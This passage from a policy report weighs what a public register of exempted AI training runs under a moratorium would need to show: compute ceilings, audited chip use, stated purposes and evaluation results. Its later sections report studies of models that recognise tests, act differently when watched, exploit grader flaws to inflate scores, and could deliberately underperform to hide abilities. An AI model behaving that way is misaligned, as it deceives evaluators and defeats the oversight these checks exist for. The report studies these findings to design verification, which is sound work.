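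### Cumulative ceilings for models and developers

A developer can easily avoid a separate ceiling for each run by training one model in several runs. The EU counts cumulatively, so its 10^25 threshold applies to all the training that a model has received. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For a parent model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that would allow more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP of further training before those duties apply, over 30 times the MIRI draft's limit for post-training. The rule is meant to spare small modifiers a regulatory burden, and a moratorium could not copy it.

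A register should count all the computation behind a model, including the training of any earlier models it was built from. If a run starts from DeepSeek-V3, the cumulative total starts at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the parent model's developer never disclosed its training compute, the entry could give an independent estimate and label it as one.

Adding up a model's ancestry still misses runs that contribute to it indirectly. Consider three invented exemptions held by one owner, each with a ceiling of 3 × 10^24 FLOP:

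| Run | Starts from | Role in the project |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Nothing | Trains a base model |
| 22 | Nothing | Trains a model that writes synthetic data |
| 23 | Run 21's model | Continues training on run 22's data |

The model from run 23 has a cumulative total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, including its parent's compute. Run 22 also contributed, but it is not an ancestor, so only the developer's total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP includes it. A developer's total would also cover separate models whose parameters the developer later merged. The register should therefore list both figures and attribute the developer's total to the controlling owner, so that the owner can't split it among subsidiaries.

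Each total should have a ceiling. The granting body can set the ceiling for a model and its ancestors when it approves the first run. It could raise a developer's ceiling by a published amount whenever it approved a new project, and readers could then see which companies had received the largest allowances. A single ceiling for every developer would be unfair, because a company with ten unrelated medical projects would reach it long before a university with one. The register software would have to count each run only once in the developer's total, even if several later models descended from it.

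Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. A register could apply the same rule to ceilings. A developer that expected to exceed its ceiling would have to report this and request a higher one before continuing, and an unexplained overrun would be a clear breach.

### How wide the bands should be

The register doesn't need to give the computing ceiling as a range, because the ceiling is a round number that the developer requested and the granting body approved, and a rival can't tell from it how much computing power the developer will use.

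No band for the amount of computing power used should extend across the developer's ceiling, because readers would not be able to tell whether the developer had exceeded it. If the bands were powers of ten, a developer with a ceiling of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could use 9 × 10^24 and still appear in the band from 10^24 to 10^25. The simplest way to prevent this is to publish the amount as a proportion of the ceiling, either less than half, between half and the whole, or more than the whole.

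A band from half to all of the computing power granted covers a factor of two. A rival who knew the number of chips and the dates, and guessed that utilisation was between 25% and 50%, could already estimate the total that closely, so publishing the band would give the rival little new information. It would still show which developers repeatedly used less than half of their grant, and the granting body should have to explain why their next requests were as large.

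A band of the same width would suit installed capacity. Estimates from satellite images can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so a narrower band would give rivals more precise figures that most outsiders couldn't check. Inspectors would have the exact figures in both cases.

A developer could object that publishing even a wide range for the computing power used reveals too much once the public also knows the model's test scores. The two figures are more sensitive together than separately, which may justify publishing the computing power later.

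### Why a fixed ceiling permits stronger models

As algorithms improve, the same ceiling permits a stronger model each year, but estimates of the rate differ considerably. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months up to 2019. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

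| Estimate | Halving time | Annual gain | What 10^25 FLOP would be worth after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 1.7 times | 5 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Amodei's guess | 6 months | 4 times | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.5 × 10^27 |

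The last column shows how much computation a developer would have needed at the start to get the same result. Small differences in the rate compound, so after three years the slow and fast ends of Ho and colleagues' interval give figures that differ by a factor of about 25. A government that wanted to keep the permitted capability constant could not know whether to cut the ceiling to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP or to 7 × 10^22 FLOP.

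None of these estimates covers 2026 or a moratorium. AI systems now do part of the research, which may have sped up progress. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research might slow it, although enforcing them would be much harder than counting chips. The estimates also come from image recognition and language, and progress in reading medical scans may be faster or slower.

If a halt delayed training runs but let research continue, software improvements would accumulate until someone could use them in a large run, and progress would then jump. Lifland (2026) calls this a software overhang in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. An exempted run would be the first legal chance to use those improvements, so the later the exemption, the more a developer could achieve under the same compute ceiling.

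Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the thresholds. The panel would use broad capability tests as a guide and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. The researchers say the tests are imprecise, so the panel should leave a substantial safety margin. In the EU, the Commission can update the AI Act's thresholds without a full vote of Parliament.

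When an exemption is renewed, its ceiling on computing power should be set under the current rules rather than carried over automatically. Each entry should show when the granting body set the ceiling. Lower ceilings would be hard on a hospital group without the newest algorithms, because the leading AI companies could do more with the same allowance. The granting body could make an exception for such a developer if it explained why, but it would be relying on the developer's own account of how far behind it was.

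### Company totals alongside single entries

Entries for single runs can't show how a developer uses the rest of its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, propose that AI companies slow down by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable. Companies would publish how they use all their chips so that competitors and the public could check that they had moved them.

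Under the proposal, a company logs every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user or owner. It converts the hours into a common unit and uses both AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into categories. It then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies it. Larsen and Dean (2026), who reposted the proposal on their group's blog, illustrate the result with invented shares for a company before and after a slowdown.

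| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would also publish its method, the ratios it used to compare different chips, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects from the "other research" category, giving projects that used more computation a higher chance of selection.

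The random sample of 30 projects is a good test of the category it covers. If a tenth of the computation in that category went to disguised capabilities research, the sample would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one disguised project. If the proportion were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Readers would also have to recognise a disguised project from the company's own description. If they recognised only one in five, the chance of detecting any would fall from 96% to 45%. The sample does not cover the larger categories, such as serving customers, so auditors would have to check those from the logs.

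Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand a determined company. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. They have not presented trial results for this claim, and in the blog post they say they are not very confident in any given detail. If the 6% refers to a company's total computation, the error would still be too large for a register. For a company with 200,000 H100-equivalents, 6% is 12,000 chips, which at 35% utilisation would perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. That could hide an entire run the size of the exempted one, even though a 6% error is tolerable for measuring a general slowdown.

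The other weaknesses are more familiar. The company writes the logs and has a reason to classify jobs generously. Many projects improve both safety and capabilities, and a company can do research on computers that it doesn't own. Executives could lie, or staff could conceal work from them. Dean and Larsen recognise these risks, and want companies to make the disclosures through a channel that carries legal liability for false statements, such as financial reporting. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals, addressed the classification problem by suggesting that companies publish the code and results of work that counted as safety research, so that they would have nothing to gain by hiding capabilities research there. That would be a stronger deterrent than 30 descriptions, but it would reveal far more.

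*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that verifying only high-level totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and use, will not be enough. Lifland is more optimistic about the value of totals, but he treats public disclosure as desirable and verification by auditors as essential. The auditors must confirm both that the computation they can see matches the company's claims and that there is no hidden computation elsewhere. Without the second check, he argues, a government that requires approval for each training run can't be sure that unapproved runs are not taking place on other chips.

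Published totals would still help an outsider who otherwise had only the register entries. For the company with 200,000 chips, one exempted run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days would take about 8 million of its 144 million chip-hours, or 5.6%. If the company reported that 20% of its computation went to capabilities research, the run would account for 8 million of those 29 million chip-hours. The other 21 million would be enough for two and a half more runs of the same size. The company might have used them for small, legal experiments, but a reader with both the entry and the 20% figure could ask what they were used for.

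The company would have to publish its total chip-hours, at least as a range, to make that comparison possible, because a percentage alone can't be converted into FLOP. It would also have to report exempted runs on a separate line. Otherwise, it could classify a medical model as either kind of research, whichever suited it.

Dean and Larsen designed the disclosures for AI companies, but many exempted developers would be hospitals, universities or carmakers that rent their chips. In a cloud company's disclosure, the hospital group's entire run would appear under "serving customers", together with everything else other companies did on rented chips. The data centre's operator would therefore have to report training by its customers separately.

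## How far can outsiders check a stated purpose or an evaluation result?

Outsiders can't observe a training run's purpose or its evaluations. They can't tell from outside a data centre what is being trained there, and even an accurate compute total doesn't show what a run is for. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave, take place on the developer's own computers, often before anyone outside the company has heard of the model. For both fields, a reader of the register would start with only the developer's statements.

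The stated purpose and evaluation result fields become more useful if the developer must make claims that an employee, an inspector or a later user of the model could find to be false. Nobody appears to have designed such fields for a moratorium, so the proposals below are inferences from the draft agreements and from research on commercial models.

### Free text and closed categories

A free-text purpose field suits unusual projects, but the wording is often too vague for anyone to contradict. The register could instead require each developer to choose one category from a closed list with published definitions. The activities named in the MIRI draft's carve-outs provide a starting point for that list.

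If developers choose a purpose from a closed list, readers can count the runs in each category and compare them. They might see that one medical run had a compute ceiling ten times higher than any other medical run. The hospital group's ceiling is close to the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, a general-purpose language model, so a reader who found it among much smaller medical runs would have good reason to ask what the extra compute was for. A developer that changed direction would also have to change its category on a dated line, whereas vague free text could cover both the old and new projects.

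However, a dishonest developer can choose a false category as easily as it can write a false description. A standard list of functions would have prevented vague entries in the UN satellite register, but not false ones. A category is weak evidence of a run's purpose, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, unless its definition includes facts that someone could check, as in these examples.

| Category | What the definition could require | What would contradict the entry |
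|---|---|---|
| Medical technology | Scans, patient records or laboratory data as the main training data; a named clinical partner | Engineers see mostly general text or code in the data; the partner has never heard of the project |
| Self-driving vehicles | Data from vehicle sensors or driving simulations; an existing vehicle programme | The company has no vehicles and is hiring specialists in language models |
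| Safety evaluation | Named tests that the run makes possible; a report of the results | No report appears; the model turns up in a product |
| Other | A written description and a separate vote by the granting body | Depends on the description |

The "other" category needs the strictest conditions because it would attract both developers whose projects fit no other category and developers who do not want anyone to compare their projects.

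The purpose category shows what a project is for but not what the model can do, because a general language model can summarise patients' notes and also write software. A second closed field could list the kinds of training data. Belfield suggests that developers describe their data, including how much of it is biological sequences, to help governments judge whether the model might have dangerous biological abilities. Companies often treat their datasets as commercial secrets, but a list of broad types, such as scans, general text, code and biological sequences, would reveal little. Any engineer who handled the data would know if the list was false.

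Beside the two closed fields, free text would be needed mainly to justify the ceiling.

### Safety research and capability research

The boundary between research that makes AI safer and research that makes it more capable is the hardest to define. A company that wants to keep improving its models during a moratorium has a reason to call that work safety research.

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, but work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, so the rule depends on the boundary between that work and other model development. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. Amodei said that even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. He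 recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might extend its own over time.

The exemption has a sensible justification, because a company needs to test its new model and may find that the model is its best tool for fixing security flaws. But it makes the rule very hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. It also notes that, according to Amodei's essay, an evaluator could make that decision. The essay does not promise that anyone will log which jobs used the new model, or publish the log.

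Anthropic's recent safety work shows how close safety and capabilities research can be. Mathur reports that the company is strengthening its pre-training data and its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which a model practises during that stage of training) to improve alignment. Better tasks and better data are also two of the main ways to make a model more capable. Repairing a task that rewards cheating makes the model more honest and also teaches it to solve the task properly. An inspector could read every line of the code for such a repair and still not know which category to put it in. Auditors who sort a company's computation by use face the same difficulty.

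Under the actual rule, an engineer who saw a colleague using the new model on the sixth day would learn almost nothing about whether the company was keeping its promise, because an honest company would be using the model too. If the rule barred all use for 14 days, she would know that the company had broken its promise.

A register could avoid part of the problem by defining the exempt category by what a run produces instead of what the researchers intend. The MIRI draft exempts safety evaluations, a narrower category than safety research. For example, a developer might train a model with a deliberate flaw to find out whether existing tests detect it. The granting body could require the developer to report the test results, keep the model out of products and never develop another model from it. The exemption would then be much less useful to a developer who secretly wanted a more capable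 model, even if nobody could prove that motive. The developer would still learn which training techniques worked, and conditions on the model could not prevent that.

### The parent model and the deliverable

The choice of parent model can contradict the stated purpose. A model that the hospital group trained from scratch on scans alone could do little except interpret images, but one built from a leading general-purpose model might keep most of its parent's other abilities, and a modest amount of further training could strengthen them. The parent also determines whether the MIRI draft's ordinary limit or its lower post-training limit applies.

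Researchers can check a declared parent model if the parameters of both models are public, because further training usually leaves a model's parameters much closer to its parent's than to those of an unrelated model. If outsiders can only send questions to the finished model, they can look for mistakes and phrasing that it shares with the parent, but these are weaker evidence. When both models are private, only employees and inspectors can check. A false answer, if discovered, would be strong evidence of abuse, because a developer is unlikely to forget which model it started from. The field should therefore ask for the exact version of the parent, or the word "none".

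A stated deliverable is something the project will produce by a given date. If the register lists "a model that reads chest scans, in use at four hospitals by June", doctors at those hospitals would know whether they were using it, and other radiologists could ask how well it worked. A purpose such as "medical technology" is too vague to check this way. Like the primary outcome of a clinical trial, the deliverable is useful only if the developer fixes it in advance.

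Honest projects also fail, so a missing deliverable is weak evidence of abuse. Suppose the deliverable does not appear in 60% of abuses and 20% of honest projects. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which would raise the probability of abuse from 2% to only about 6%. The evidence would be stronger if the developer then asked for another exemption with the same purpose and ceiling, as with Japan's whaling permits.

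### Permitted uses and the fate of the model

Outsiders can check a list of permitted uses more easily than a list of forbidden ones. If an entry forbids only military use, someone has to find a military user to show a breach. If it permits the model only to read scans in the group's own hospitals, finding the model anywhere else shows a breach. A doctor at another hospital who received a sales offer for it could report the discrepancy without knowing anything about AI.

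The entry should also commit the developer to deploying, sealing or deleting the finished model. Deployment is easiest to check because users can try the model. For example, someone could ask the hospital group's model to write a computer program. A competent answer would suggest that the group had trained it on much more than scans or had started from an undeclared parent model.

A sealed model is one that the developer keeps but may not run, perhaps because investigators might need it after an accident. Outsiders would have to trust whoever held the model to keep it sealed, and an independent custodian would be more credible than the developer. The register entry could name the custodian and set a date for reviewing the seal. Without a date, the model could stay in storage until public attention had moved on and the developer felt free to use it.

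Deletion is almost impossible to prove. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who watches an operator erase one copy can't rule out others, and the developer will usually have saved many checkpoints during training. The monitoring devices for AI chips described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would not solve this problem, because an attacker might have to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. If a supposedly deleted model later reappeared as the parent of another, the developer's only innocent explanation would be theft. The register should therefore label "deleted" as the developer's own statement, with the date and the name of any witness.

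### How much of an evaluation result to publish

A register could publish an exact score, a result against a threshold, or a bare statement that testing took place.

| Content of the field | What outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Whether others get a similar score from a released model; whether the score has risen since the parent model | Depends heavily on the method, and shows rivals how strong the model is |
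| "Met", "not met" or "not tested", for each stated threshold | Whether a later test gives a different result; whether the developer did what the threshold requires | Does not show how close the result was |
| Statement that testing took place | Almost nothing, unless the evaluator denies it | A developer could make it truthfully after one easy test |

A threshold result is more useful than a bare statement because the granting body can attach consequences to it, such as stopping the run if the model can carry out cyberattacks without help. The "not tested" option matters as much as the other two because, without it, a developer that skipped a test could leave the field blank, and many readers would assume the model had passed.

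A threshold is useful only if it is well defined. The AI Futures Project considers requiring a company to keep the existential risk it poses below a limit such as 1% a month, but warns that such a rule would be less robust because risk assessment is subjective. If a company estimated its own risk at 0.9%, nobody could show that the estimate was wrong.

Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, shows the problem with looser thresholds. In one exercise, teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological and chemical risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,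 agrees but asks what number would have changed the verdict. A register entry that contained only "not met" for both models would not show that the estimate had nearly doubled.

Thezvi also rejects Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not reached a threshold for autonomy. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a more advanced internal model, although thezvi considers the two models close in capability. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A register entry would therefore have to state which version the evaluator tested. Otherwise, a developer could submit one version for evaluation and keep using a stronger one.

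### Naming the evaluator and the tests before training

As in clinical trials, a developer that chooses its tests after training can run ten and report only the three that went well. Belfield points out that if a company names its evaluators before training, others can check whether it followed through, both when testing begins and at release. He also thinks clear declarations from some companies would make vague ones from others look worse.

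Companies already promise much of this in general terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for evaluations, oversight of whether the company follows its policy, and conditions for halting development or deployment. A register would turn these policies into commitments about a particular run.

If an entry names the evaluator, the evaluator can contradict the developer's account. For example, a university laboratory that never received the model could say so, and one that did could object to a misleading summary. This works best if the evaluator does not depend on the developer for its next contract. Under the law that Amodei proposes, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run mandatory tests. The granting body could similarly choose the evaluator for an exempted run.

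Naming an evaluator in advance also makes a refusal visible, because the developer can't quietly find another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model had said so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Evaluators can also work with restricted evidence. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The register entry could therefore let the evaluator record that it had declined or that the developer had withheld evidence.

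Publishing the test questions in advance would let a developer train its model to answer them. The evaluator could instead publish the name of the test, the threshold and a cryptographic commitment, which is a code computed from the secret questions. Once the evaluator released the questions, anyone could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had replaced them, though this would not show that the questions were good.

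### Why a score misleads without its method

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Cheating means getting a passing mark without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks the answer.

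The highest of these figures is more than 23 times the lowest. If a register set a 40-hour threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under one scoring method and above it under the other two. A developer could choose the method that put its model on the preferred side of the threshold without misreporting the result. METR had also warned in May that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the two higher figures exceed that limit. A register entry that gave only "71 hours" would omit the scoring method, the other results and METR's warning.

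The set-up of a test can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive environments that people can solve. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information the model receives at each step. On 3 September 2026, the foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% on its standard harness and 99.9% on another. The foundation uses the standard harness for comparisons because it is the same for every company's models. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the information a model keeps available during a long task.

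Someone comparing two companies' models should use the 62.7%. A body enforcing a moratorium would usually care more about the 99.9%, because it wants to know what the model could do with the best possible support from its owner. METR's survey of safety policies found that companies already intend to evaluate models in ways that don't underestimate their full abilities. But if the register's threshold were 80% and the entry did not specify the harness, the developer could report "not met" and cite a genuine score.

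Each result in a register would need a short note of its method, covering the model version, the harness and tools, the number of attempts allowed and how cheating was treated. If the granting body fixed all of these when it set the threshold, it would need to publish them only once, and each entry could contain little more than the result.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-specified test assumes that the model behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. Current language models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.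 The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models.

Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they noticed one unprompted or acted on it. They consider their scores an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

If an evaluator reports that a model never mentioned being tested, that gives readers little assurance that the model didn't recognize the test. Heidari and colleagues examined six models whose parameters are public and found, in every one, internal signals that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested, and the internal signals barely predicted which answers would contain one.

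The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether a model working on a long task would respect a warning it came across. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

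This seems to be because the models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong aim shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

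The researchers work for OpenAI, matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and studied only six models. Still, their result contradicts the simple assumption that models behave better when they know they are being watched. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models.

A small experiment with an Anthropic model found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line explained that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in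 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single environment and called the findings very tentative.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that the belief that they are being tested is influencing its models' actual choices more often. Its investigators looked for this influence using tools that read a model's internal signals. They found it in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for the three previous models listed in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell in which direction to adjust the results.

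### What a published "not met" is worth

Deliberate underperformance is the most serious possibility for a register, because a developer could keep an exemption by making its model look weak. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which warns that models could temporarily reduce their performance on tests of dangerous abilities. A model might do this on its own or because people instruct it to.

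An invented example shows how much it would matter if models hid abilities from the test. Suppose 10% of exempted models have some forbidden ability, and the test finds it in 90% of those models and mistakenly in 5% of the others. After a "not met" result, the probability that a model has the ability falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If 30% of the models that have the ability hide it successfully, the test finds it in only 63% of them, and the probability after a "not met" result is about 4%. If all of them hide it, the probability stays at about 10%.

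Evaluators can reduce the problem if they have more than chat access to the model. With the model's parameters, they could train it briefly on the task, which makes an ability harder to hide. They could also run the same test with and without a line that tells the model what is being measured, as peralice did, and report any large difference. In that experiment, for example, Fable 5.2 would have met a 20% threshold without the line but not with it. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report, alongside a test's results, how easily models recognise the test. In a register, the evaluator could add "test recognised" to the result so that readers would give a "not met" less weight.

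This warning would help least with tests of behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use depends on a large stock of customer records, and a sealed or deleted model has no customers. Realistic tests also go out of date. OpenAI warns that a scenario that seemed real to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. If an exemption lasts a year, the tests the evaluator named at the start may no longer be suitable by the end. The evaluator should be able to replace them in a dated entry that gives the reason, while the threshold stays the same.

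All of this research concerns language models. If the hospital group trains a model from scratch to mark tumours on scans, the model is unlikely to recognise that it is being tested, and a "not met" would be about as reliable as the evaluator who reported it. If the group starts from a general-purpose language model, the doubts about test recognition apply in full. Readers would therefore need to check the parent-model field before deciding how far to trust the result.

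## Which fields reveal the most to rivals and prove the least?

Some facts about an exempted run would be valuable to a competitor but almost useless to someone looking for abuse. To identify them, the register's designers would have to weigh each field's verification value against its leakage, meaning the useful information a rival could not have found out without it.

Publishing the operator's name is not leakage if the cloud company has already announced that it hosts the developer. A fact that only embarrasses the developer, or helps a copyright holder sue it, is not leakage either, because no rival gains from it. Developers may still call such facts trade secrets, so the granting body should ask what a competitor could do with them.

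A moratorium would limit how rivals could use a leaked method, but they could still apply it to runs below the threshold, to their own exempted runs, and to anything they trained after the moratorium ended.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Governments negotiating over weapons have long faced a similar problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain it with a model of two states, one of which could secretly arm. The other could respond by arming too or by going to war. A deal would spare both of them the expense, but it has to meet two requirements:

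1. The state that could arm may want to cheat, so the other state's chance of detecting cheating must be high enough to deter it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. It is stricter if the state could arm quickly, or if the new weapons would greatly change the balance of power.
2. If satellites and spies give the monitoring state a good enough chance, the two can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, the monitored state has to admit inspectors or report information.
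3. This openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also reveal weaknesses that would help the monitoring state in an arms race or a war.
4. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. Openness must stay below that level, which is the security requirement.

Let τ_min be the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and τ_max the highest that the monitored state can safely allow. A deal that depends on inspections or reports is possible only if

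τ_min ≤ τ_max

If openness revealed nothing except compliance, some workable level would always exist, and the chance of detection would never have to reach 100%.

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could watch shipyards during the years it took to build them. They failed to limit land and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles after American negotiators gave up their demand to inspect any site at any time. Inspectors used a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

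A developer's refusal to publish its training methods would be weak evidence of abuse, because an honest developer would refuse too. In the same way, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that protected him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. But Iraq had another reason for secrecy, because the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him and could have passed on what the inspectors saw.

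The case studies show that negotiators worried about the trade-off, but not how many deals it prevented. In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make agreements possible. The cases are also all military, while a register would expose mainly commercial secrets, and to everyone instead of one treaty partner. The model is still useful because governments would decide whether to join, and some would stay out or leave fields blank if entries revealed too much about their leading companies.

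According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off between proving compliance and revealing secrets is worst where the restricted activity shares a site with other secrets. A ban on producing nuclear material involves a few large plants, while a ban on turning it into weapons could require inspections of many military bases. Similarly, for AI, Baker and colleagues consider declarations of chip ownership much less sensitive than declarations of chip use, which contain the model's parameters and the developer's algorithms. By this reasoning, a register can include fields on chips and ceilings fairly freely, but should be most cautious about architecture, code and data.

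### Architecture, training code and data

A model's architecture is the design of its network, including the number of parameters and how they connect. The best argument for publishing it is that outsiders could calculate the training compute from the model's size and the amount of data, without relying on the reported number of chips.

The developer would supply both the model's size and the amount of training data used in the calculation. If it had trained for longer than the exemption allowed, it could understate the amount of data until the result fell below the ceiling, so the calculation would check little more than the developer's arithmetic. If the developer released the model's parameters, anyone could read its size from the files, so the size field would be unnecessary. If it kept them private, a rival would learn from the field which design had been worth training at full scale,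 and could skip many failed experiments.

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would keep a whitelist of approved training techniques. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use nothing else, and inspectors would check this by reading the code. Publishing the architecture would also let outsiders compare it with the list, but they would be relying on the developer's own description. A one-line statement that inspectors found only approved techniques would give them as much evidence of compliance and reveal less to rivals. The whitelist would make the names of the techniques less secret, but a rival would still benefit from knowing how the developer combined them, including the size of each part and the training settings.

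Outsiders also could not tell from a detailed design whether the model was dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers have no strong basis for predicting how the inputs to AI development affect a model's abilities.

The case for publishing the training code is stronger in principle, because the code determines what the chips do. Independent programmers could check it for miscounted computation or an undeclared purpose without having to trust the inspectors. However, they could not confirm that the published code was the code that ran. Repeating the hospital group's run to compare the results would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would itself break the moratorium.

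Publishing the code could also undermine the moratorium. The MIRI draft restricts research on algorithms because better methods would make small, legal runs more dangerous. If exempted developers published their code, the best new methods would spread to everyone training below the limit. Computer scientists often share their code publicly, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that this would have to change for high-risk research. A register should therefore not publish the code even if the developer is willing.

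Confidential inspection also carries some risk. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could read code and data at the training site but could not take data or storage devices away. The government responsible for the run would supervise and log their access and guard against copying. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests a narrower form of access, in which high-risk organisations keep an auditable record of important activities and give inspectors selected parts on request. The precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which governments declare relevant activities and open facility records during inspections.

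A detailed description of the training data would have more public uses than the code. Belfield thinks it could show whether a developer had taken steps against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data. He also mentions allegations that companies keep their datasets secret to hide copyrighted material. If a register named the data sources, each supplier could contradict a false entry. For example, if the hospital group listed a clinic that had never given it any scans, the clinic could say so.

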